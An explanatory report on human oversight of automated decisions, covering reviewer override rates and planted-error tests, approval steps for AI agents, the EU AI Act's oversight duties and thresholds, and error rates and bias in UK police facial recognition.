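An override rate is easy to measure, and the EDPS suggests using it as a performance indicator for human oversight. As early as 2019, the ICO warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). Routine agreement alone doesn't show that reviews are inadequate, since reviewers of an excellent system should agree with it most of the time.

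Let $w$ be the share of the software's rejections that are wrong, $d$ the share of those that the recruiter reverses, and $f$ the share of correct rejections that she reverses by mistake. Her override rate is

$$o = wd + (1-w)f$$

A single override rate is compatible with very different reviews. For the 6,000 red candidates, an override rate of 5% could arise in any of these ways:

| Wrong rejections by the software | Share of these reversed | Share of correct rejections reversed | Good candidates still rejected |
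|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 20% | 25% | 0% | 900 |
| 20% | 10% | 3.75% | 1,080 |

The log looks the same in the first and last rows, even though the recruiter makes no mistakes in the first. In the last, most of the people she rescues shouldn't have been rescued, and she overlooks nine out of ten good candidates.

Combining different kinds of decisions makes the override rate even less informative. If the recruiter turns down 500 of the 1,000 green candidates and never overturns a red rating, she has overridden 500 of 7,000 outputs, or about 7%. That figure could suggest that she reviews independently, even though she let every rejection by the software stand. A company should therefore calculate the rate separately for green, amber and red candidates. A rate of zero among the red ones would be hard to explain if a sample showed that 5% of them were good.

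The company can plant errors to measure how many the recruiter catches. The EDPS recommends regularly introducing artificial anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly reviewers respond, as long as this doesn't harm anyone or impair the reviewers' performance. Suppose the company hides 50 invented but clearly strong applications among the red ones, and the recruiter rescues 20. She catches about 40% of such errors, though with 50 tests the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 54%. If she also rescues 5% of the real red candidates, and none by mistake, the software wrongly rejected about 0.05 / 0.4, or 12.5%, of them. That is about 750 people, of whom she rescued 300.

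This estimate will make the recruiter seem better than she is if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones. She may also pay more attention for a while if she suspects a test, which is partly the purpose of the exercise but makes the result less representative.

A high override rate can also be a bad sign. The EDPS considers a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly to be flawed in design, and says it shouldn't be deployed until it is fixed. The ICO likewise suggests that frequent reversals after complaints may point to a problem with the system. However, the reversal rate for contested decisions can't be applied to all decisions, because people with good grounds are probably more likely to complain. If reviewers reverse 60 of 300 contested rejections, it doesn't follow that 20% of all 6,000 rejections were wrong.

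An override rate also becomes less useful once it is a target. A recruiter who has to override 5% of outputs can meet that target by advancing every twentieth red candidate without reading any applications.

### Approval steps for AI agents

The recruiter's software only produces a score. An AI agent, a system that uses tools and completes tasks with little supervision, could read the applications, look up information about candidates, draft a shortlist, send rejections and book interviews. The ICO ran a call for evidence on such agents from 8 October to 20 November 2026. *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026), by the law firm TLT, lists automated decision-making among the call's six themes and reports that the responses will feed into the statutory code of practice.

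According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects an organisation to choose deliberately how much an agent may do on its own, and to set permissions and approval thresholds that match the risk. An approval threshold is the level of risk at which the agent has to stop and ask a person. The emerging approaches the ICO cites include requiring human approval for high-risk actions, giving agents access only to what they need, and limiting which tools they can use. The ICO also suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. It accepts that approval steps add friction but thinks they may be necessary.

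In the example, the agent could book interview rooms on its own but would need the recruiter's approval to reject anyone. Her approval would presumably have to meet the same criteria as before to count as meaningful involvement. If she just clicks "yes" on a prompt that reads "Send 6,000 rejections?", she has reviewed no more than she did with the dashboard.

Approval by action also keeps the recruiter from seeing the candidates the agent leaves out, whereas on a dashboard she could at least see their names. Suppose the agent drafts a shortlist of 200 and asks for permission to invite them. The recruiter reads all 200 applications and approves the invitations, but she is never asked about the other 8,800 candidates, because leaving someone off a list doesn't trigger a request. A company that relies on approval steps would need to require approval for leaving a candidate out, and the recruiter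 would then have 8,800 more applications to read.

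## The EU AI Act's duties for people who supervise high-risk systems

The AI Act is an EU regulation that sets stricter rules for AI systems that pose greater risks. It entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement and decisions on public benefits. The Act divides responsibility for human oversight of these systems between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

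Suppose the benefits office with 10,000 files buys its scoring system from a software company. The company is the provider and the office is the deployer. The system's default is threshold B, at which it flags 98 honest claimants and 120 of the 200 people with undeclared income. A caseworker checks these 218 alerts before the office stops anyone's benefit.

### What the provider and the deployer must do

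*Article 14*, published online by the European Commission, requires the provider to design the system so that it can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For instance, the software company might build a button for clearing an alert and specify that a caseworker must read every flagged file.

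The provider must also supply instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these to state how accurate the system is, which metrics the provider used, what could reduce the accuracy, and which oversight measures the system needs. They must cover the system's performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". *Article 15* requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't specify a figure or metric.

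A provider could therefore declare an accuracy that is correct but nearly useless. At threshold B, the system classifies 98.2% of the files correctly, but flagging nobody would be almost as accurate. It would help the caseworker more to know that 45% of the alerts are wrong and that the system misses 40% of the true cases. Article 13 also requires, "where applicable", information that enables deployers to interpret the output, so there is a good argument that the provider must give the office these figures. The office would still be wise to ask for them before it buys the system.

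Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Article 26 doesn't define support. Time is an obvious example, but the deployer remains free to organise its own resources, and the article sets no minimum time or limit on workload like the one the EDPS recommends in its checklist.

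The office must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform both the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

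Article 14(4) lists five things that the provider must enable the deployer's overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For the caseworker, they would mean roughly the following:

- **(a) Understand and monitor the system.** She must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to detect anomalies. She should know which claimants it handles badly, such as seasonal workers with irregular pay. She also needs to see patterns across files. If an update makes the system flag everyone who recently changed banks, a screen that shows one file at a time will hide this from her.
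- **(b) Remain aware of automation bias.** The Act considers this especially important for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, as this one does. The provider could put a warning in the manual, or it could hide the score until the caseworker has noted her own view. The wording arguably allows either.
- **(c) "Correctly interpret" the output.** A score of 0.9 for undeclared income doesn't mean that the claimant hid it deliberately or that the sum is large. The caseworker would be better able to judge the score if the system also told her that an employer had reported higher wages for March than the claimant had.
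- **(d) Disregard, override or reverse the output.** She must be able to do this "in any particular situation", or to decide not to use the system at all. The provider has to supply a function for clearing an alert. Whether she can use it without a manager's signature depends on the office, which is why Article 26 requires it to give her authority.
- **(e) Intervene or stop the system.** The Act mentions a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". For a factory robot, the safe state is usually standing still. A benefits system that froze all payments when it stopped would harm far more people than the 98 false alerts. Here a safe state presumably means that payments continue and new files wait for a person.

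### Two people for remote biometric identification

Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

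Requiring two confirmations reduces false matches but also loses some correct ones. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones, and their mistakes are independent. Together they confirm only 4% of false matches but reject 19% of correct ones. Like a higher threshold, the rule suits situations where acting against the wrong person is worse than missing the right one.

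The rule doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats the second check as disproportionate. Authorities have the most reason to use such systems in these fields, so national laws could remove much of the protection. A police force can't decide for itself that the second check is disproportionate, though. A football club looking for banned fans at the gate, if data protection law allows this at all, would always need both checks.

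Even where the exception applies, Article 26 prohibits police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output of post-remote identification, which searches recorded material instead of a live feed.

### Who is responsible for a changed threshold

None of these articles specifies who sets the threshold. Under the GDPR, the benefits office is responsible for it as the controller, even if it keeps the software company's default. If the office changes the default, it might also become the provider under the AI Act.

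According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider. The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines this as a change after the system's release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose.

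If the software company assessed the system at both thresholds and its instructions allow either, the office can switch from B to A without becoming the provider. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe any changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance.

If the instructions provide only for B, it is less clear whether switching to A would be a substantial modification. The switch would reduce the share of correct alerts from 55% to 25% and give the caseworker 650 files to review instead of 218, so oversight measures designed for B might no longer work. The office could reply that it had changed only a setting, not the model. This argument would be stronger if the company had declared the system's accuracy as an AUROC, which is the same at every threshold. But even if the switch isn't a substantial modification, the office would probably breach its duty to follow the instructions.

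A deployer also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An office that used a general-purpose chatbot to rate claimants' risk of fraud could take on a provider's duties without changing any code.

After such a change, the software company is no longer the provider of that specific system. It must still give the office technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. A company can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Before buying a system, an office that wants to adjust its threshold should therefore have the company write the permitted range, and the error rates across it, into the instructions.

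The Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on how responsibility is divided between companies, according to the think-tank report *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (CERRE, 2026). The guidelines could settle whether a threshold is an ordinary setting or part of the system that the provider assessed.

### What the 2026 law changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). A separate proposal to amend Article 22 of the GDPR is still under negotiation.

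Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk duties:

| Type of system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring, biometrics and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

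The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The Commission had proposed linking the new dates to the availability of technical standards, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension.

The rules cover a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit scoring system after December 2027 without taking on these duties. This gives providers a reason to release systems early. Systems intended for public authorities, such as the one in the benefits office, will eventually have to comply even if nobody changes them.

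The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also weakened the duty to promote AI literacy, which applies to AI systems generally, not only high-risk ones. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. According to the recitals, they now have to take measures to help staff develop it. The lawmakers thought a strict duty would not suit every organisation and would burden smaller companies in particular.

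The change doesn't affect the separate requirement in Article 26 that overseers be competent and trained, but that requirement won't apply to the benefits office before December 2027. Until then, the office could offer its caseworker an optional online course and argue that it had met the literacy duty, even if she learned little from it.

### Guidelines and standards

The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI* (2026) in May. They help organisations work out whether a system is high-risk, but do not explain how to supervise one. Bollard, King and colleagues report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) that guidance on the duties themselves is to follow. The vendor Secure Privacy reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final guidelines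 by the end of the year. It does not appear to have adopted them by early December.

On 16 November, the Commission also published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers must complete before they use a high-risk system. The assessment has to describe how the deployer will carry out human oversight, so it would be a good place for the benefits office to explain how many files its caseworker can handle. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until 15 January 2027.

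The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to develop standards for the Act, including on human oversight. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard's reference in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. In July 2026, the amending law still described the standards as delayed. Because the compliance dates are fixed, providers may have to comply with Article 14 before a standard is finished.

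Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*. Providers can use it to prepare, but following it does not create the same presumption of compliance.

### Whether the Act requires oversight that works

Critics object that the Act requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias but doesn't require anyone to prove that the overseers catch errors. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one expert points out that people don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because it isn't always clear how a model reached its result. So an overseer can be aware of automation bias and still be unable to tell which outputs are wrong.

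Suppose two offices use the same system at threshold B. In the first, the caseworker has 15 minutes per file and correctly clears 70% of the 98 false alerts, leaving about 29 uncorrected. In the second, the caseworker has 5 minutes per file and clears 30%, leaving about 69. Both caseworkers have read the manual, know about automation bias, and can override or stop the system. Both offices could therefore show that their caseworkers have every ability listed in Article 14(4), although the second office wrongly stops the benefits of more than twice as many people.

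Defenders of Article 14 can point to the rest of the Act. Article 14 treats oversight as a safeguard especially for risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. These include risk management under Article 9, which requires providers to test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. A standard could add detailed tests of the controls and warnings that overseers use. Authorities can also cite the word "effectively" in Article 14 to object to a design that appears to comply but that people can't use in practice.

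These answers hold for the provider. If the software company tests its screen with caseworkers and they miss most of the planted errors, the company would struggle to argue that people can oversee the system effectively. But it can't test the staff of every future customer, or predict that one office will allow only 5 minutes per file. Article 26 requires the office to monitor the system, but doesn't expressly require it to measure how many errors its caseworker misses.

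The instructions for use could close part of this gap. If they required each deployer to have a second person recheck 50 reviewed files every quarter, Article 26 would require the office to do so. However, a provider that includes such requirements may lose customers to a competitor that requires less, unless a standard makes all providers include them.

Better oversight can also be worth its cost to the deployer. McClune (2026) argues in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that the person in the loop needs a real job, and that oversight should cost a little at first and save a great deal later. In the first office, 54.5 hours of review spare about 69 honest claimants a wrongful stop. The office may not notice this benefit, though, because the claimants would have borne most of the harm.

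### Where the Act and Article 22 overlap

A high-risk system remains high-risk under the AI Act even if meaningful human review takes its decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22 applies to certain decisions, whereas the Act's oversight duties depend on a system's purpose. Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines explicitly keep such systems in the high-risk category, because human involvement doesn't change what a system is for or the area in which it is used.

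| Situation | AI Act oversight duties | Article 22 of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Software stops a benefit because of a score | Yes | Yes |
| A caseworker meaningfully reviews the file before stopping the benefit | Yes | No |
| A payment company's software blocks an account for suspected fraud | Probably not | Yes, if the effect is serious enough |
| An AI safety component controls a lift | Yes | No |

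The Act's oversight duties probably do not apply to the payment company, because Annex III's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

Complying with either the AI Act or the GDPR doesn't guarantee compliance with the other. Suppose the benefits office lets software stop payments but appoints a trained overseer who watches the error rates, can reverse any decision and can halt the system. This could satisfy the AI Act, which generally doesn't require a person to approve each decision. It requires oversight in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Under the GDPR, the decisions would still be solely automated, so the office would need an exception.

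If a caseworker carefully reviews every file instead, the office no longer needs that exception. It still has to follow the provider's instructions, keep logs and monitor the system. Article 26 also requires the office to tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system, even when the system only assists with a decision.

The AI Act requires deployers to use the information from the provider's instructions in their data protection impact assessments under the GDPR, so the error rates at thresholds A and B would belong there too. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher quoted by IAPP, suggests that organisations can use the GDPR as a guide when planning their oversight. The regulators' tests of meaningful review would be a good starting point for the benefits office.

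The Commission and the European Data Protection Board are working on joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact, as the EDPB and EDPS confirmed in January 2026. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported in June that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines could usefully clarify whether a caseworker's review that is meaningful under the GDPR also counts as effective oversight under the Act, or whether someone must separately watch for patterns that can't be seen in any single file.

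## Police face matching and air-passenger screening

British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at busy London stations in a pilot of live facial recognition, software that compares people passing a camera with photographs on a watchlist. The pilot produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). London's main police force, the Metropolitan Police (Met), had a nearly identical false alert rate in the year to September 2025, with 10 false alerts from more than 3 million faces, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. But the Met's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that its deployments also led to 962 arrests. If each arrest followed a correct alert, at most about 1 in 100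 of the Met's alerts were wrong, whereas the station pilot's only alert was wrong.

The difference comes from the base rate, which is the share of people scanned who are on the watchlist. When that share is very small, most alerts can be false, and the people who check the alerts become the main protection for anyone not on the list.

### How the threshold changes the number of false alerts

Face-matching software scores how similar two images are and alerts officers when the score is above a threshold. The most detailed public test of the Met's software is Mansfield's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023), a report by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute. In summer 2022, about 400 volunteers, mostly extras from acting agencies, walked past the cameras at five real police deployments in London and Cardiff. The laboratory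 later ran the footage through the software, NEC's NeoFace, at several thresholds. It used a watchlist of about 178,000 photographs so that rare errors would show up, then scaled the false alert rates down to a more realistic list of 10,000.

Suppose 3 million people pass the cameras and 1,000 of them are on the watchlist, a base rate similar to what the Met's arrests suggest. The laboratory's rates would then give these results:

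| Threshold | Wanted people found | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 940 | 1,950 | 67% |
| 0.58 | 880 | 810 | 48% |
| 0.60 | 850 | 420 | 33% |
| 0.62 | 820 | fewer than 120 | under 13% |
| 0.64 | 790 | fewer than 120 | under 14% |

The last two rows give only upper limits because the test was too small to measure lower rates. At 0.64 the software made no false matches.

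Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.58 finds 30 more wanted people and produces 390 more false alerts, or 13 for each additional person found. Before any human review, the cost rule supports this change only if missing a wanted person is at least 13 times as bad as a false alert. That may be true of a murder suspect but is much less plausible for someone who missed a court date, so a single threshold for a watchlist that includes both will be wrong for some of the people on it.

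A similarity score isn't the probability that a match is correct. In the example, about 67% of alerts at a threshold of 0.60 are correct. If the police moved the same cameras to a location where only 1 in 100,000 people was on the watchlist, about 6% would be correct with the same software and threshold. An officer who has learned to trust alerts at the first location could easily trust them too much at the second.

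The software compares every face with every photograph on the watchlist, so a list ten times as long produces roughly ten times as many false alerts. Adding people whom the police have little reason to look for therefore makes a false alert more likely for everyone who walks past.

British police have a national standard of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces, which is easy to meet and is a poor guide to how reliable the alerts are. In the example, a force looking for 1,000 wanted people could produce almost 3,000 false alerts and still comply. Mansfield cites a false alert rate of about 0.1%, roughly the limit, and a recognition rate of 72% for earlier versions of NeoFace. At those rates, four out of five alerts in the example would be false.

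### Error rates by ethnic group

At a threshold of 0.56, the software wrongly matched 33 volunteers with someone on the large watchlist. Of these, 22 were Black, 8 were Asian and 3 were White, although White volunteers made 45% of the walks past the cameras and Black volunteers 29%. At 0.60, it wrongly matched 4 Black, 2 Asian and no White volunteers. Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance at 0.60 or above and recommended using those settings where operationally possible.

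The recommendation makes sense, but six people are too few to show that the software treats the groups equally at 0.60. The laboratory counted a system as equitable if the difference between groups wasn't statistically significant, and when there are few errors, a real difference can fail to reach significance. Its estimates for a typical Met watchlist suggest that the error rates do differ. At 0.60, the software would wrongly flag about 1 in 4,700 Black women, 1 in 4,300 Black men and 1 in 4,600 Asian men, compared with fewer than 1 in 10,000 White people. At 0.56, it would wrongly flag 1 in 920 Black women. A higher threshold greatly reduces the number of Black people wrongly flagged, even if it doesn't remove the imbalance among the people who are still wrongly flagged.

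Missed matches had more to do with conditions on the street. At a threshold of 0.60, the software recognised 86% of the Black volunteers, 89% of the White ones and 91% of the Asian ones, differences that could be due to chance. On the most crowded day, it recognised 91% of the volunteers taller than 170 cm but only 77% of the shorter ones, probably because taller people hid them from the camera, a problem that no threshold can fix.

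The Met counted 10 false alerts from 3 million faces, far fewer than the 420 or so that the laboratory results would predict at a threshold of 0.60. The force probably uses a stricter threshold, though shorter watchlists or newer software could explain part of the difference.

Eight of the 10 false alerts involved Black people. According to BBC News, the Met called this a very small sample and said the imbalance wasn't statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on the share of people scanned who were Black. If half were Black, eight or more of the 10 false alerts would involve Black people about 5% of the time by chance alone. If 30% were Black, this would happen about 0.2% of the time, and chance would be a poor explanation. The watchlist's makeup could also contribute to the imbalance, since false matches usually pair people of the same ethnic group and sex.

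### What an officer can check before and during a stop

After an alert, an officer has moments to decide whether to approach someone who is walking away. The officer can compare the camera image with the watchlist photograph and look for anything that rules the person out, such as an obvious difference in age or height. According to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*, the Met's system wrongly flagged 10 people, and officers spoke briefly to six of them and didn't stop the other four. This doesn't necessarily mean that officers caught 40% of the errors, because they may have lost sight of those four people rather than recognised the mistakes.

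Once an officer stops someone, the officer has far more evidence for checking the match, but by then an innocent person has already suffered some of the harm the review is meant to prevent. Shaun Thompson, who volunteers with a group that tries to keep teenagers away from knife crime, walked past the Met's cameras at London Bridge in February 2024. As Ball describes in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (2026), officers told him he was wanted and tried to take his fingerprints. They let him go after 30 minutes, once he had found photographs of his passport on his phone.

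The software had mistaken Thompson for his brother, who was on the watchlist, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, a law firm's summary. An officer comparing two faces is least likely to notice this kind of error, because brothers often look alike to people too. Identical twins in Mansfield's test scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, as high as two photographs of the same person normally do, so a threshold strict enough to separate them would also miss many wanted people. Officers can settle such a case only with other information, which a person carrying identification can provide quickly. Someone without identification may need much longer than Thompson did.

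It would help if officers treated the alert as a reason to ask a question, not as an identification. Asking for a name first lets an officer check the match without accusing anyone, whereas saying "you are a wanted man" assumes the match is right and leaves the person to disprove it. If officers logged what they checked before the stop and what ended it, the force could also learn which false alerts a closer look at the images could have caught.

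The Met is moving some of the monitoring away from the street. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the force tested cameras mounted on lampposts in Croydon for six months, with staff monitoring them remotely and officers nearby to identify the people matched. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, and the police made 173 arrests. The force planned to bring such cameras to the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Remote staff may have more time and better screens than an officer in a crowd. But an officer is likely to trust a match radioed by a colleague more than one sent by a machine, even if the colleague only glanced at it.

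### How Essex Police chose a threshold

Essex Police uses different software, from Corsight. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial* reports that Big Brother Watch criticised the force for planning to use a threshold of "0.6 or above" to treat ethnic groups equally. That figure came from the laboratory's test of NEC's software. The two programs may calculate similarity differently, so 0.6 on one could be a much stricter or looser setting than 0.6 on the other.

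The force then had its own system tested by the University of Cambridge and later by the National Physical Laboratory. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the force paused its deployments after the Cambridge study found that the cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people correctly than people from other groups. The laboratory found a similar difference but didn't consider it statistically significant.

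Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (May 2026) gives an unusually open account of how the force then settled on a threshold of 55. The Police Chief Scientific Adviser, Paul Taylor, advised against going below 50 unless the need was exceptional. He also saw no support for going above 55, because the police might miss offenders who were a threat to the public. A threshold of 51 would find 1.7% more of the people on the watchlist but increase the proportion of false alarms by 0.23%, which he thought was not necessarily worth it.

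These two percentages are hard to compare because they apply to groups of different sizes. Suppose 30,000 people pass the cameras in a day and 10 of them are on the watchlist. If both figures are percentage points, the system would find one more wanted person about every six days at the lower threshold and produce 69 more false alerts a day, or about 400 for each extra person found. Essex doesn't say which of the laboratory's three watchlist sizes the figures refer to. If they come from the list of 180,000 photographs, a list of 1,800 would reduce the extra false alerts to about 4 for each extra person found, and the lower threshold could be a reasonable choice.

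At a threshold of 55, the system identified only 50.7% of those on the watchlist in an experiment with paid actors, and incorrect identifications were extremely rare, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause*. Whether this threshold is too strict depends on what the police would otherwise do. People the camera misses are usually no harder to find than before, but flagging an innocent person creates an encounter with the police that would not otherwise have happened.

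The finding about Black people concerns correct alerts, so it's a different problem from the one in London. If the system recognises wanted Black men more reliably than wanted White men, a larger share of the White men walk past without being stopped. Essex says its data on alerts, interventions and arrests don't indicate any disparity, but those data leave out everyone the cameras missed. The force also doesn't routinely record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists. To detect a difference in recognition rates, the force needs tests like those in the two studies, with people it knows are on the list.

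### The law on live matching

The UK has no statute specifically on police facial recognition. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in a case brought by the campaigner Ed Bridges. Ball writes that the court found an interference with privacy that was not in accordance with the law, and insufficient safeguards against racial and gender bias. But it accepted that a police force's own policy could in principle provide an adequate legal basis.

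Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), and the High Court of Justice gave its judgment on 21 April. Page explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (2026) that the court had to decide whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough to justify interfering with people's rights, and that the Met won on both grounds. Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case* reports that the court found sufficient constraints to prevent abuse. Page argues that the challenge was framed narrowly and left significant questions unanswered. The judgment doesn't settle whether the Met's reviews are good enough, because a policy can clearly describe when and where the police may use cameras without setting a suitable threshold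 or requiring officers to check a match properly.

The litigation had some effect before the ruling. Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn't over* says that the Met narrowed its watchlists in September 2024, removing broad categories such as victims and associates of other people on the list, and that it paid Thompson a settlement. He is seeking to appeal. The group also reports that the government has committed to putting a legal framework before Parliament, while planning a fivefold increase in use of the technology.

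### Searching stored photographs

Police also search for faces after a crime by comparing an image from a CCTV camera or phone with stored photographs. The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and police run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

When face matching on the street makes a mistake, police stop the person in front of the camera. When police search a database for an unknown person in a CCTV image, a wrong match does that person no harm, but it may make someone whose photograph is in the database a suspect in a crime they know nothing about. Some people in the database may have been arrested years ago and may live nowhere near the scene.

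In December 2025, the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the Cognitec software that the database uses. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a test collection of about 180,000 photographs and 3,914 searches for people who weren't. In the second kind of search, any suggestion above the threshold is wrong. These are the results for three thresholds:

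| | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct person found, if in the collection | 99.8% | 99.0% | 91.9% |
| Wrong person suggested, if not in the collection | 32.6% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| of which White people in the search image | 11.6% | 0.04% | 0.0% |
| Asian people | 43.7% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Black people | 51.0% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black women was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for White women. An average for all Black people would have hidden most of this. The software also made far more mistakes with people under 42 than with older people.

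The software's accuracy at finding the right person also varied by group, but in a different pattern. At the 0.90 setting, it found 98% of Asian, 91% of White and 87% of Black people who were in the collection. The strictest setting removed the false suggestions for every group, but the software still missed people in some groups more often than in others.

The laboratory also estimated who would be the top suggestion if the demographics of the people in the search images resembled those of the people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would make up 27% of the wrong top suggestions, although they accounted for about 7% of arrests. White men, who accounted for about 69% of arrests, would make up 29%.

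In the laboratory test, at a threshold of 0.85, 0.2% of searches for someone who wasn't in the collection produced a wrong suggestion. The real database is about 100 times larger. If errors grew in proportion to the number of photographs, as they do when they are rare, up to a fifth of such searches could produce a wrong suggestion. This is a rough estimate, because the real database has a different mix of people and CCTV images are usually worse than those in the test.

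### Why police chiefs reversed a higher threshold

Documents seen by Wilding and Boffey for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the report came out. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with at least one possible match from 56% to 14%.

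That fall doesn't measure how many criminals the police failed to identify, because a wrong suggestion also counts as a possible match. If the council had raised the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 and real searches had behaved like those in the laboratory, the software would have found only about 7% fewer of the people who were in the database. On those assumptions, even if every possible match at the higher threshold was correct, about 41 of the 56 searches in every 100 that originally returned a possible match must have returned only wrong suggestions.

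The forces could fairly reply to this calculation that the laboratory used mostly sharp, well-lit photographs. A blurred CCTV image of the right person may well score below 0.90, so many of the lost leads could have been genuine. The council could have tested this by taking a few hundred searches from cases that police had since solved by other means and counting the correct and wrong suggestions at each threshold. The number of leads is a bad substitute for this test because it always rises when the threshold falls, however poor the additional leads are.

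The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold is now in use. According to the Home Office's summary, the software at its operational setting returns a match in over 99% of searches for people who are in the database. In the laboratory's test, it reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, which suggests that the current threshold is in that range.

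The Home Office replied that people are involved at every step and that trained officers carefully review the results before anyone takes further action. It had also bought new software, due for operational testing in early 2026, and asked the police inspectorate to examine the issue. According to its summary, the new software "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation", but police could still choose other settings. The old software also had a threshold at which it made no false matches in the test, and police abandoned a stricter setting within a month because it returned too few matches. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Met's use of facial recognition, told the journalists that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

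By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from database searches. A mistake that an investigator eventually notices is more likely to lead to questioning than to an arrest, but nobody knows how many people the police have questioned after a wrong match.

### How much the human check can correct

A trained operator first compares the search image with the photographs the software returns. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and looks for other evidence. Two people therefore see each confirmed match, as Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act would require for some uses of remote identification, though that law doesn't bind British police. The Home Office treats the result as intelligence and doesn't allow police to base decisions solely on it.

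Face-recognition researchers made a similar point in evidence to the UK Parliament. They wrote that in legal and forensic work, people make the final decision by selecting faces from lists of candidates, so the software doesn't "recognise" anyone. The accuracy of the whole process therefore depends on how well operators compare strangers' faces. This wasn't measured in the laboratory's two reports, which tested only the software and explicitly excluded operators' decisions.

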